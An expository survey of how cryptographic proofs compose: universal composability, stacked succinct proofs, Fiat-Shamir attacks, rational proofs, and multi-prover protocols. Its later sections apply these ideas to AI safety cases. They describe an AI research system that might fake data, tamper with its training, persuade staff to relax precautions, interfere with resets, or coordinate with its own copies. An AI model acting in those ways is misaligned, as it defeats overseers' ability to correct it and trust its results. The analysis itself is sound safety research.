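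Constructive cryptography, a related approach developed by Ueli Maurer, treats a protocol as a way to construct a stronger resource from weaker ones, such as a secret channel from a public channel and a shared key. A second protocol can then build on the secret channel, and the errors of the two protocols add. Any reference string or registered key is listed among the starting resources, so the setup assumption is explicit. *Abstract Cryptography*, a related work by Maurer and Renner, aims for results that hold in any model of computation, whereas Canetti specifies his machines in detail.

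### What a verifier gains if it only wants the truth

A verifier that tosses fresh coins and keeps no secrets already has the s × e bound on false acceptances, without any setup. UC also guarantees that the prover supplied a witness in this session rather than copying someone else's proof. But its guarantee about false statements can be slightly weaker than one would expect.

For example, take a protocol that uses a reference string to realise the ideal party for proofs, and add 256 random bits, r, to the string. Let G be a generator that stretches 128-bit seeds to 256 bits. Change the verifier so that it accepts the statement "r is an output of G" without a proof. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, so the statement is almost certainly false, but a cheating prover can read r and get the statement accepted every time.

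The altered protocol still realises the ideal party. The simulator picks a seed, sets r to G's output on it, and sends the ideal party the seed as a witness when the prover makes the claim. The environment can't distinguish this r from a random one, so it can't tell that the statement is true in the simulation and false in the real protocol. The altered protocol is sound only for statements fixed before the string is drawn.

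The gap closes if the simulator, when it faces a cheating prover, draws the string exactly as in the real protocol and only keeps a trapdoor, such as the decryption key for a public encryption key. A statement that is false in the real protocol is then also false in the simulation, so the simulator has no witness to send. Anyone who needs only soundness should therefore check how the simulator generates the string, or ask for a separate proof of soundness.

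### What the ideal party leaves out

A protocol that realises an ideal party guarantees only what that party's program specifies. The ideal party for proofs accepts a witness from anyone who has one. In the mafia fraud, Carol relays Alice's answers without ever holding Alice's secret, so a protocol that allows this fraud doesn't realise the ideal party. But if Alice gives Carol the secret, the ideal party accepts Carol's proof, and so does every protocol that realises it. Checking whether the prover did the work itself requires defining a different ideal party.

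The ideal party also knows which party sent each message. Canetti and Fischlin assume channels that identify the sender, and they use the names to stop a cheat from relaying someone else's commitment. Such channels can't be built without some prior setup either. Canetti's survey describes protocols that build them from a service where parties register public values under their names. If the service registers Bob's terminal as the jeweller's, the relay attack works again.

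The ideal party must also be able to compute R(x, w). It can check whether a relabelling turns one graph into another, or whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle. But nobody can write a program that checks whether a translation is faithful or whether a medical summary leaves out nothing important. Without such a program, there is no ideal process to compare the protocol with, so the composition theorem doesn't apply.

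A designer can replace such a claim with one that a program can check. In Chiesa and colleagues' protocol, for example, the claim is that a physician's signed judgments support a conclusion. A UC protocol for this claim would guarantee that the prover had the signed judgments, whatever other protocols were running alongside it. If the physician was wrong, even the ideal party would accept the wrong conclusion.

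## Do proofs stay sound when they are built into other proofs?

Universal composability covers sessions that run side by side. Designers also stack proofs, with each new proof showing that a verifier would accept the one below it. This saves work only if the proofs are succinct, meaning much shorter than the computation they are about and much faster to check than the computation is to run. Succinct proofs that consist of a single message are called SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge).

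Valiant (2008), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, introduces the idea with a computation so long that each generation has to hand it on to the next. Each generation wants to pass on the current contents of the machine's memory, with a proof that they are correct. A full record would be far too long. For a machine with a megabyte of memory that has run for a trillion steps, it would fill an exabyte. Valiant's solution builds up one short proof:

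1. The first proof shows that one step leads from the starting state to state 1.
2. The second shows that its author has seen a valid proof for state 1, and that one step leads from there to state 2.
3. Every later proof does the same for the state before it, and is no longer than the first.

Chiesa and Tromer (2010) extended this from one machine to networks of computers that don't trust each other, and *Proof-Carrying Data* (Chiesa 2010) develops the idea further. For example, six computers could add up their numbers by passing along partial sums, each with a proof that the sender added correctly and that the sums it received also had valid proofs.

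Stacking became practical later. Many succinct proofs use elliptic curves, and checking a proof made on one curve requires arithmetic with a different modulus from the one that proofs on that curve handle well. *Zecale* (2020) credits Ben-Sasson and colleagues with the first practical version, which alternates between two curves, each suited to checking proofs made on the other. The Mina blockchain uses such a system, called Pickles, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), and checking a proof takes the same time however many layers lie beneath it.

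### Why each layer needs an extractor

In an argument, accepted proofs of false statements are hard to find, but many exist. Suppose a hash function supplies the verifier's coins, and each opening message lets a prover cheat with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. A cheating prover has to try about 2⁸⁰ opening messages to find one that works. But if there are 2²⁰⁰ possible opening messages, about 2¹²⁰ of them lead to an accepted proof of a false statement.

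The claim "there exists an accepted proof of x" is therefore true for practically every x, including false ones. An outer proof of that claim could be perfectly sound and still give no reason to believe x.

Valiant fixes this by having the outer prover show that it knows an accepted proof of x, not just that one exists. This is knowledge soundness with the inner proof as the witness, so an extractor can recover the inner proof from an outer prover that convinces the verifier. An efficient algorithm has then produced the inner proof, and such an algorithm can find an accepted proof of a false statement only with negligible probability.

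### The cost of rewinding through layers

The extractor for the top layer runs the prover, perhaps several times, and outputs the proof from the layer below. Together, the prover and extractor form a prover for that lower layer, so the next extractor has to run both. If each extractor takes c times as long as the algorithm it works on, extracting through d layers takes cᵈ times as long as running the original prover. With c = 100, five layers multiply the time by 10¹⁰, and ten layers multiply it by 10²⁰.

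The growth can be even faster. Many security proofs guarantee only that the extractor's size is some power of the prover's. If that power is 2 and the prover has size 2²⁰, the extractors have sizes 2⁴⁰, 2⁸⁰ and 2¹⁶⁰ after one, two and three layers. An algorithm of size 2¹⁶⁰ can break most cryptography by brute force, so the security proof no longer yields a contradiction. It therefore can't rule out a cheating prover, although there may not be one.

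Merging proofs in a binary tree reduces the number of layers for a billion steps from a billion to 30. But if each layer multiplies the extractor's running time by c = 100, the extractor still takes 10⁶⁰ times as long as the prover.

The problem also arises inside a single succinct proof, when an extractor must recover a long text from a tree of hashes one level at a time. *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge from a Knowledge Assumption* (2012) reports that Bitansky and colleagues avoided it by making the tree wide and shallow. With a thousand branches at each node, a billion pieces of text need only three levels. The 2012 paper itself instead considers a stronger assumption about how fast the extractor runs.

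### The same growth in interleaved sessions

The number of rewinds can become very large even when proofs are not stacked. Shoup and Gennaro found this problem in a decryption service in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (2001, first version 1998). The service publishes X = xG and keeps x secret. A sender picks a random r, sends rG, and masks the message with a hash of rX. The sender also attaches a one-message Schnorr proof that it knows r, and the service decrypts only if the proof is valid.

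Several papers had claimed that this scheme resists attackers who can request decryptions, because anyone who knows r could decrypt the message anyway. A security proof would need a simulator that answers these requests without x, by extracting r from the attacker. The simulator does this by rewinding the attacker to the point where the attacker received the challenge in its Schnorr proof, then supplying a different challenge.

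Suppose the attacker makes three ciphertexts in order, choosing each r by hashing the challenges from the earlier ones. It then asks for the decryptions in reverse order:

- For ciphertext 3, the simulator rewinds once.
- For ciphertext 2, it rewinds to the second challenge and changes it. The attacker now makes a new ciphertext 3 and asks for its decryption first, which takes another rewind, so there are two in all.
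- For ciphertext 1, the attacker makes new versions of both later ciphertexts. The simulator needs one rewind to change the first challenge, one for the new ciphertext 3 and two for the new ciphertext 2, which makes four.

Three ciphertexts take seven rewinds, and t ciphertexts take 2ᵗ − 1, even if every rewind works the first time. For 40 ciphertexts, that is about 1.1 trillion. Each ciphertext is in effect a session in which the attacker is the prover, and the sessions are nested, so the first to open is the last to close.

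Shoup and Gennaro claim only that known techniques can't prove the scheme secure, not that it is insecure. Some earlier papers had simply assumed that there is an extractor that never rewinds, but Shoup and Gennaro consider that assumption too far from standard ones.

Their own scheme doesn't need extraction. A hash determines another group element Q, and the sender includes rQ in the ciphertext, with a proof that rG and rQ contain the same r. In the security proof, the simulator answers the attacker's hash queries, so it can set Q = tX for a number t that it knows. It then divides rQ by t to get rX, which is all it needs to remove the mask. The sender's proof only has to establish a fact about two group elements, so ordinary soundness is enough.

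### Reading the witness from the prover's hashes

Many succinct proofs allow straight-line extraction if we model the hash function as a random function. In the standard construction, due to Micali, the prover writes out a long encoding of its witness, hashes the pieces together in a tree, and sends the final hash, called the root. Another hash turns the root into coins, and the prover opens the few pieces of the encoding that the coins select.

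Nobody can know an output of a random function without querying the function, so the prover must have queried every piece of the tree. The extractor can log all the queries and answers. It looks up which input produced the root, then which inputs produced the values in that input, and so on down to the encoded witness. It runs the prover only once.

In a stack of proofs, the witness at each layer includes the proof from the layer below, and the extractor can look up that proof's root in the same log. Forty layers take about 40 searches of the log. Rewinding multiplies the time by a factor c at each layer, so even with c = 2, forty layers would multiply it by about a trillion.

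*Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with straight-line extraction, a stack of proofs has a knowledge soundness error no larger than that of a single proof. This error is the highest probability that a prover gets a proof accepted and extraction fails. If a single proof has error κ, earlier bounds for a stack of N proofs were about N × κ, while the new bound is κ. With κ = 2⁻⁸⁰ and a billion proofs, the old bound is about 2⁻⁵⁰ and the new one is 2⁻⁸⁰.

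The factor N disappears because the lone prover has every proof in the stack available before it chooses which one to output. In the s × e bound for many sessions, it had to guess in advance which session would end in a false acceptance. Here, it runs the cheating prover once, reconstructs the entire stack from the log, searches for a place where a valid proof accompanies a wrong step, and outputs that proof.

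The difference matters most when the final size of the stack is unknown. Blockchain services called rollups carry out computations for many users and post one proof for each batch, so the main blockchain doesn't have to repeat the work. Chiesa and colleagues describe a simplified version of such a system with no limit on N, so a bound of N × κ guarantees nothing for it.

For one family of succinct proofs that is common in practice, they give the bound

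q × κ₀ + 4q²/2^λ,

where q is the number of hashes the prover computes, κ₀ is the error of the underlying interactive protocol, and λ is the length of the hash in bits. With q = 2⁶⁰, κ₀ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and λ = 256, this is about 2⁻⁴⁰, whether there is one layer or a million.

### What deployed systems assume

This theorem does not directly cover the systems people use. In those systems, each layer has to prove that the verifier of the layer below accepted, and that verifier computes hashes. If the hash is modeled as a random function, it has no program, so there is no ordinary computation to prove. Valiant pointed this out in 2008, and later results suggest that succinct stacked proofs don't exist if the parties have only a random function to work with.

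One workaround is to use a stronger idealised function, such as one that signs each of its answers. A proof can then show that the signature is valid instead of querying the function again, but real hash functions don't sign their answers.

Deployed systems replace the random function with a real hash function, whose code the next layer can include in its statement. Designers usually choose parameters that make a single proof secure and assume that the whole stack is equally secure. Before Chiesa and colleagues' work, this assumption had little support. With a real hash function, the extractor has no log of the prover's queries to read, so the available analysis relied on extractors whose size grows very quickly with depth.

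They justify the practice by analysing a clumsier system. In it, every proof carries a list of all the hash inputs and outputs that the layers below used, and the final verifier checks the list against the random function. Their theorem covers this system, but its proofs grow with every layer. If each layer needs 1,000 hashes and each entry takes 100 bytes, the list reaches 100 gigabytes after a million layers.

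They then conjecture that attacks on the real, succinct system work no better than attacks on the clumsy one. An attack that did better would have to exploit the code of the hash function. The conjecture doesn't extend to deployed designs that rely on knowledge-of-exponent assumptions, for which finding useful numerical bounds is still an open problem.

### When the program can compute the coins

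Attacks that exploit the hash function's code exist for some protocols. Barak's zero-knowledge protocol is sound because the prover has to commit to a program before it sees the verifier's random string r, and can cheat only if the program outputs r when given the commitment. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces r with a public hash of the commitment. A cheating prover can then commit to a program that computes this hash. The program outputs r, so the prover can get any false statement accepted.

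The trick would fail if the hash were a random function, because no short program could compute the hash. The trick also fails if the verifier derives r with a secret pseudorandom function, as in the protocols that withstand restarts.

Cryptographers had long known such examples but regarded them as artificial. Then Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a widely studied succinct argument that has practical uses. It builds on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that checks a computation stage by stage, using random coins at each stage. An error survives the check only if it happens to suit the coins. In the attack, the computation being proved includes a program that evaluates the hash that generates the coins. The program can therefore compute the coins that will be used to check it and produce errors that suit them.

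Khovratovich and colleagues show that for any program and any output, they can write a second program that computes the same function, and then produce an accepted proof that the second program gives the chosen output. So whether one can trust a proof may depend on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Matthew Green explains the attack in *how to prove false statements part 2* (Cryptography Engineering, 2025) and takes it as a warning that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in the real world. Bruce Schneier finds the situation highly contrived and doesn't expect practical attacks, though he agrees that it limits what anyone can prove in general (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier on Security).

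The risk probably depends largely on who writes the program. In the most practical form of the attack, the cheater has to supply a specially built program, so a verifier that wrote the program itself is at less risk than a service that proves whatever its users submit.

One defence is to allow only programs too simple to evaluate the hash. A stack of proofs can't use this defence, because every layer has to evaluate the hash to recompute the coins of the layer below. Every stack therefore contains the hash evaluation that the attack mainly relies on, though this doesn't make every stack insecure, since an honest program uses the hash only to check a proof.

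Researchers have started to look for repairs. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) seek a way to derive coins that stays secure when the attacker can use the hash function's code. In *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, Afshar and Goyal construct step-by-step proofs for programs that process streaming data. The security of these proofs rests on standard assumptions that one can test by challenging an attacker to break them, so it doesn't depend on treating a hash as a random function.

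Barak, Lindell and Vadhan conjectured in 2003 that some hash function can safely replace the verifier's coins in every three-message public-coin proof. Nobody has proved this, and there are strong barriers to deriving it from standard assumptions. Even if true, the conjecture would not cover succinct protocols, because these are arguments rather than proofs.

### Succinct proofs beside other protocols

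A universally composable protocol must allow extraction without rewinding. A simple way to add this to a succinct proof is to attach the witness, encrypted so that only the simulator can decrypt it. But the proof is then at least as long as the witness, so it is no longer succinct.

Chiesa and Fenzi (2024), in *zkSNARKs in the ROM with Unconditional UC-Security*, show that both Micali's construction and a later one on which many deployed systems are based are universally composable as they stand. A designer doesn't have to add anything to the proof. "Unconditional" means that the result needs no hardness assumption beyond a limit on how many hashes the attacker computes. The simulator finds the witness by reading the attacker's queries to the random function, just as the extractor does for a stack.

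The result requires modeling the hash as a random function. Fenzi's slides present it in a setting where all protocols share the same function. To imitate an honest prover without a witness, a simulator typically picks the coins first and then sets the function's output to match. This is called programming, and it is impossible with a real hash function.

*Universally Composable SNARKs with Transparent Setup without Programmable Random Oracle* gives constructions that don't need to program the random oracle. Instead, the definition includes a restricted helper with more than polynomial computing power, much like the slow simulators in other relaxations of universal composability. The ideal party also has to change, but the new version keeps the usual soundness and zero-knowledge and can replace the old one in a larger protocol. A second construction, based on Chiesa and Fenzi's work, achieves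 a slightly weaker form.

These theorems show that a succinct proof stays sound when it runs alongside any other protocol that uses the same random function. They don't cover a proof whose statement is about computing that function, so proofs built into other proofs still depend on the conjecture about real hash functions.

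## Can a prover gain by answering many sessions badly?

The protocols so far have to withstand a prover that will do anything to get a false statement accepted. A verifier that pays for answers can instead assume that the prover wants to earn as much as possible. In *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012), the verifier pays a reward that depends on the prover's messages and the verifier's coins. The expected reward is highest when the prover answers correctly, so the verifier does not check whether the answer is right.

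The rule comes from the study of forecasting. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to what they predicted and what then happened, so that they do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### Paying for a count

Take the problem of counting how many ways of setting a formula's variables to true or false make the formula true. For "x or y", the answer is three out of four. A formula with 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ settings, too many for the verifier to try, but it can easily test one:

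1. The prover reports a count. The verifier divides it by the number of possible settings to get a fraction q.
2. The verifier picks one setting at random and tests it.
3. It pays 2q(2 − q) if that setting makes the formula true, and 2(1 − q²) if not.

For "x or y", the payments are:

| Reported count | Paid if the test gives true | Paid if the test gives false | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
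| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 (correct) | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the true fraction is p, a prover that reports q earns 2(p − q)² less than an honest one, so it does best by reporting p. It sends only the answer, without a proof, and Azar and Micali show that one such message is enough for a large class of counting problems. When the number of rounds is fixed, rational proofs can handle much harder problems than ordinary proofs, under standard conjectures.

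The incentive to be exact can be extremely weak, though. With 50 variables, a prover whose count is off by one loses about 10⁻³⁰ of a unit. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* (2018) therefore studies protocols in which a wrong answer costs the provers a noticeable amount.

### Two lazy answers beat one honest one

Azar and Micali's prover has unlimited computing power, so it can find the right answer without effort, but a real prover has to do the work. In the counting protocol, a prover that always reports half of the possible settings earns exactly 1.5 without reading the formula. An honest prover's expected reward is at most 2. If the lazy prover can answer two problems while the honest one is still working on its first, the lazy prover earns more.

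Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, discovered that a prover can gain by answering many sessions badly. They were thinking of volunteer computing projects, which hand out many small tasks to whoever has a spare computer. In their example, the task is to count the ones in a string of n bits, which takes an honest prover n units of work. A prover that reports a random number does one unit of work and earns more than 1 per task on average. In the time an honest prover takes to do one task, it can answer n tasks and earn more than n on average.

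Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and takes 100 units of computing, while a guess earns 0.5 on average and takes one unit. The prover can use 100 units in total. With one problem, the prover should solve it and earn 1. With two problems, guessing at both earns the same on average as solving one, and with three, guessing is better. With a hundred problems, guessing at all of them earns 50 on average.

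For a single problem, the verifier can make up for the prover's costs by paying more. If each unit of computing costs the prover one unit of money, multiplying the rewards by 200 leaves the honest prover with a profit of 200 − 100 = 100 and the guesser with 100 − 1 = 99. But with a hundred problems, the guesser collects 10,000 in rewards, still 50 times the honest prover's 200. Any other multiplier gives the same ratio.

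The fault appears only when there are more problems than the prover can solve. At the original rates, a prover with 10,000 units of computing and a hundred problems would solve them all and earn 100 instead of 50.

### Tying the reward to the work

Campanelli and Gennaro call a rational proof sequentially composable if a prover can't earn more by spreading the work of one honest answer over several problems. More precisely, whenever its total work on those problems is at most the cost of one honest answer, its total reward may exceed the honest reward by at most a small ε. This holds if, on every problem,

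(prover's reward) / (honest reward) ≤ (prover's work) / (honest work) + a small error.

A guess that takes 1% of the work may therefore earn only about 1% of the reward. In the example above it earns 50%.

The definition has to assume the problems come at random from some distribution. Otherwise, a prover could store the answer to a particular problem in advance, or reuse work from a similar one, and earn the full reward with almost no computation.

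The verifier can satisfy the condition by recomputing a sample of the answers, as Belenkiy and colleagues had proposed. It collects answers to 100 problems, recomputes one chosen at random, and pays for the whole batch only if the prover's answer to that one is right. If guesses are rarely right, a prover that solves ten problems and guesses the rest does about a tenth of the work and gets paid about a tenth of the time. But the verifier saves no work when there is only one problem, since it has to solve one itself.

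Campanelli and Gennaro's own 2015 protocol lets the verifier work quickly on every problem, but they could prove it composable only for circuits with a particular regular shape, such as those that compute one output of a fast Fourier transform. Two years later, Campanelli and Gennaro (2017), in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations*, gave the first composable protocol for a standard class of problems, namely those that a computer can solve in polynomial time with limited memory:

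1. The prover sends the final state of the computer, including everything in its memory.
2. It sends the state halfway through the computation.
3. The verifier picks one half at random, and they repeat step 2 on that half until a single step is left.
4. The verifier checks that step and pays the full reward if it is correct, or nothing if not.

A computation of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings. If the final state is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, but the verifier's probability of finding it may be only 1/1,024. As an ordinary proof, the protocol would have a soundness error of 1,023/1,024. It is much better suited to paying for work, because a prover that has computed half of the steps gets paid only about half of the time.

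This result assumes that nobody can produce a correct step with less work than computing it, and that the prover does all its computing before the questions start. A prover that can compute during the session needs to do almost no work. It sends arbitrary states until the last round, then computes one step that fits. It fails only if the verifier's choices lead back to the first step, whose starting state the verifier knows.

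To prevent this, the verifier can demand immediate replies, but Campanelli and Gennaro expect network delays to usually be longer than the time needed to compute one step. The prover could instead use a tree of hashes to commit to all the states before the session, but this is safe only against provers with bounded computing power. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2023) also assume such provers, and report the first practical construction of this kind for general polynomial-time computations.

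All the composable protocols known in 2017 paid either the full reward or nothing. Campanelli and Gennaro didn't know whether this was necessary. Scoring rules are a problem because their rewards fall slowly as the answer gets worse, so bad answers still earn a lot.

### Pooling effort on one session

A limit on the prover's computation in each session fails in a similar way, because the prover may use time from some sessions to compute for another. Suppose an argument is sound unless the prover finds two inputs with the same 160-bit hash, and the verifier's time limit allows 2⁶⁰ hashes per session. The chance of finding such a pair grows with the square of the number of hashes, so for one session it is about 2⁻⁴¹. Adding this up over 1,024 sessions gives 2⁻³¹. But a prover that uses the time from all 1,024 sessions on a single search can compute 2⁷⁰ hashes, so its chance is about 2⁻²¹, a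 thousand times higher.

The bound of s × e still holds if e is the error against a prover with the entire 2⁷⁰ hashes. Using the wrong e is easy because a time limit seems to restrict the prover's effort in each session. Incentives raise the same problem, since showing that honesty is the best strategy in one session doesn't show that it is best when the prover can choose how to divide its effort among many.

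### An average error in place of a soundness error

Developers who train AI systems with rewards also rely on incentives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might use these incentives to argue that an AI system is safe. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system can be used safely for a particular purpose. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a model of a human judges the argument, and training rewards the systems based on the judgment.

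The system in the sketch does AI research inside the company. Developers send questions to an offline data centre, where the system works for about 12 hours and replies with something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The main worry is that the system will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

Buhl and colleagues don't claim that every answer will be right. They argue that at most a fraction ε of the answers will be wrong, which requires three things:

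- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
- At that point, debaters mostly give right answers. Random mistakes by the judges average out in training, but systematic ones don't. It must also not pay to use a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find.
- Training continues while the system is in use, so that its error rate doesn't drift above ε.

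They call the lack of a way to check the first condition a major gap. A system might avoid certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably.

Even if all three conditions hold, ε is a weaker guarantee than a soundness error, which limits the prover's chance of convincing the verifier of any given false statement. With ε = 0.1%, a system could be wrong every time about some type of question that makes up 0.1% of its work.

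### When a small average is enough

Buhl and colleagues don't know where the judges' mistakes lie, so they treat every error as if the system had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. They then argue that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions in one 12-hour run, and that a system with error rate ε is unlikely to take that many.

The chance that a system takes enough bad actions to succeed depends on whether its errors are linked. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.1%, and the system needs Z = 10 bad actions in a run to succeed. The expected number of bad actions is then one per run. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But a system with the same average error rate could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the other, so it would succeed in one run out of ten. Without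 further evidence about how errors cluster, the average guarantees only that the chance of success is at most one in ten.

Continued training limits this, because the developers have every action debated and update the system every k decisions. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the system can do only a little harm between updates. If a single decision can do harm of at most ρ, their bound on the total harm over T decisions is, up to constant factors,

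ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The part with √T is the harm done before training catches up, and its average per decision falls as T grows. The part with ε′ comes from errors that training doesn't remove, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Over a long enough period, even a low-stakes system can therefore do a lot of harm in total.

The argument also needs the runs to be separate. If the system can carry a plan from one run to the next, it can take one bad action in each of ten runs and reach Z without exceeding its average. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the system might interfere with the reset, and that copies of it might coordinate without exchanging messages. A paper may also mislead without containing a false statement, so subtle sabotage may not count as an error.

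### When one failure is too many

If a single bad action can cause a disaster, Z is 1. In the example, a run of 1,000 actions would have about a 63% chance of going wrong if errors were independent. Training afterwards doesn't help, since the harm is already done. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument doesn't work in such settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in them. One of their ideas for extending the argument is to have the system propose many candidate actions and apply the debates and training to those before it acts on any.

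They consider the argument weak with current techniques, even in low-stakes settings. When a commenter on the forum version questioned whether the setting was low-stakes, Buhl (posting as Marie_DB) agreed that this was the weakest part. Buhl thought the sketch should have put more emphasis on the risk that the precautions wouldn't last, because the system might tamper with its own training or persuade staff to relax them.

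*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general, from the viewpoint of safety-critical engineering. It objects that AI researchers tend to write safety cases after development to justify deployment, whereas other industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which includes training and checks during deployment. But the sketch calculates the risk of sabotage per run, and the total risk over the system's life may be what matters.

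*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a problem that remains even if each answer is good. Developers would have to combine many research results into one judgment about whether the next AI system is safe, and the results may share the same mistakes. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors all come from the same measurement. According to the paper, debate may not be enough here because it lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

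## What changes when the provers are copies of one AI model?

All instances of an AI model run the same weights (the numbers set in training). If the verifier tosses fresh coins in each session and keeps no secret between sessions, the bound of s × e already covers these instances, no matter how much they communicate.

Several provers can even help the verifier, if it can keep them apart. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compare the verifier to a detective questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects have spent as long as they liked preparing a joint alibi, but they can't predict the questions, and they can't confer once questioning starts. The detective looks for differences between their stories.

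Ben-Or and colleagues wanted zero-knowledge proofs that don't depend on unproved assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, so they relied instead on a physical assumption, that the provers can't communicate during the session. Isolation also lets the verifier check more. A single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any statement in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two isolated provers can do the same for NEXP, where a witness may be exponentially long.

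### The clause-and-variable test

Suppose a formula consists of clauses, each of which forbids one combination of values for three variables. With the variables x, y and z there are eight combinations of true and false. Take the formula that forbids all eight, one per clause. Any choice of values breaks exactly one clause, so at most 7/8 of the clauses can hold together. The provers falsely claim that some choice satisfies them all, and the verifier tests them like this:

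1. It picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for values of the three variables that satisfy it.
2. It picks one of those variables at random and asks the second prover for its value.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the variable they were both asked about.

The second prover's answers amount to one fixed choice of values, say all true. The provers risk failing only if the verifier picks the clause that forbids this choice, which happens with probability 1/8. The first prover must then change at least one variable, and the verifier has asked the second prover about that variable with probability at least 1/3. The provers therefore pass with probability at most 1 − (1/8 × 1/3) = 23/24. *AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) gives the general rule that if at most a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses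 can be true at once, isolated provers pass with probability at most 1 − ε/3.

If the provers can communicate, they can defeat the test on this formula with one bit. The second prover tells the first whether the verifier asked it about x. If so, the first prover changes y, and otherwise it changes x. Their answers never conflict, so the verifier always accepts, however many times it repeats the test.

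With isolated provers, 652 sequential runs bring the error below 2⁻⁴⁰. Parallel runs also reduce the error, but more slowly. The provers may communicate between runs, because the verifier picks new questions each time, but not from the moment one of them receives a question until both have answered.

If a formula has a million clauses and all but one can be true at once, the test may catch the provers only once in three million runs. To avoid this, the verifier can first use the PCP theorem to rewrite the formula so that either all the clauses can be true at once or at least a fixed fraction must fail.

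### What the copies may share

The bound of 23/24 holds for every pair of strategies, including identical ones, so it still applies when both provers run the same weights. It also covers any plan they make beforehand. Shared random numbers don't help either, since a random plan is a mixture of fixed plans, and the best fixed plan does at least as well as the average.

Honest provers may in fact need shared randomness. In the protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues, two provers replace the sealed envelope of an ordinary commitment. They share a random number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. To commit to a bit m:

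1. The verifier sends the first prover a random bit c.
2. If c = 0, the first prover replies with r + m modulo 3. If c = 1, it swaps 1 and 2 before adding, so that r = 1 counts as 2.
3. To open the commitment, the second prover reveals r, and the verifier works out m.

Suppose r = 1 and m = 0. The first prover replies 1 if c = 0 and 2 if c = 1. To pass the bit off as 1, the second prover has to claim that r was 0 if c = 0 and 2 if c = 1. It doesn't know c, so it guesses right half the time, and repeating the commitment reduces its chance of cheating successfully. If the first prover could tell it c, the second could open every commitment as either 0 or 1.

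Provers can break these protocols only by communicating while they answer, with one exception. According to *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, two provers that share entangled quantum particles can pass the clause-and-variable test every time on a certain 24-clause formula that no values satisfy, without exchanging a message. Model instances on ordinary computers can't do this.

The verifier also has to ask related questions. Aaronson and colleagues show that if it picks each prover's question independently of the others, any polynomial number of provers gives it at most a polynomial advantage over having just one. In the clause-and-variable test, the verifier benefits because the second question is about part of the first, and neither prover knows which part.

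### One prover and a few spot checks

Isolation may be hard to guarantee for programs that run in the same data centre. Chen and colleagues look for single-prover protocols, whose guarantee holds even if any number of instances cooperate. This is difficult because the claims people want to check about AI often depend on an oracle, a source of answers that the verifier can consult but can't look inside, such as a lawyer's judgment or the contents of the web. The classical theorem that one prover suffices for all of PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

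Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can handle all such computations efficiently. If the result depends on every one of a million answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. A prover that claims a wrong result for a 0.1-robust computation must give wrong answers to more than a tenth of the oracle queries. If the verifier checks 264 answers at random, the probability that all of them are right is below 2⁻⁴⁰.

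The prover must fix its list of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues give two protocols that ensure this. In the first, the prover commits to the list with a tree of hashes. This protocol takes a constant number of rounds and about 1/ε oracle queries, but it is only an argument. In the second, which is a proof, the prover sends short checksums of the list, and the two parties then run a chain of further proofs to show that each question in the list follows correctly from the earlier answers. If the questions come in d levels, each depending on the ones before, the number of rounds grows with d times the depth of the computation.

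A third protocol doesn't need robustness because it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. One query is then enough, since two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point.

Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. They suggest making such tasks robust by asking several people about the same point and taking the majority answer. But suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and one bad passage makes it unacceptable. Even with five lawyers per passage, changing three of the 50,000 answers can change the verdict, so ε is below 0.00006. The verifier would need more than 16,000 queries, while asking one lawyer about every passage would take only 10,000. The method fits questions that depend on the overall balance of many judgments much better than questions such as whether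 a program contains a backdoor anywhere.

### Restoring the prover to a snapshot

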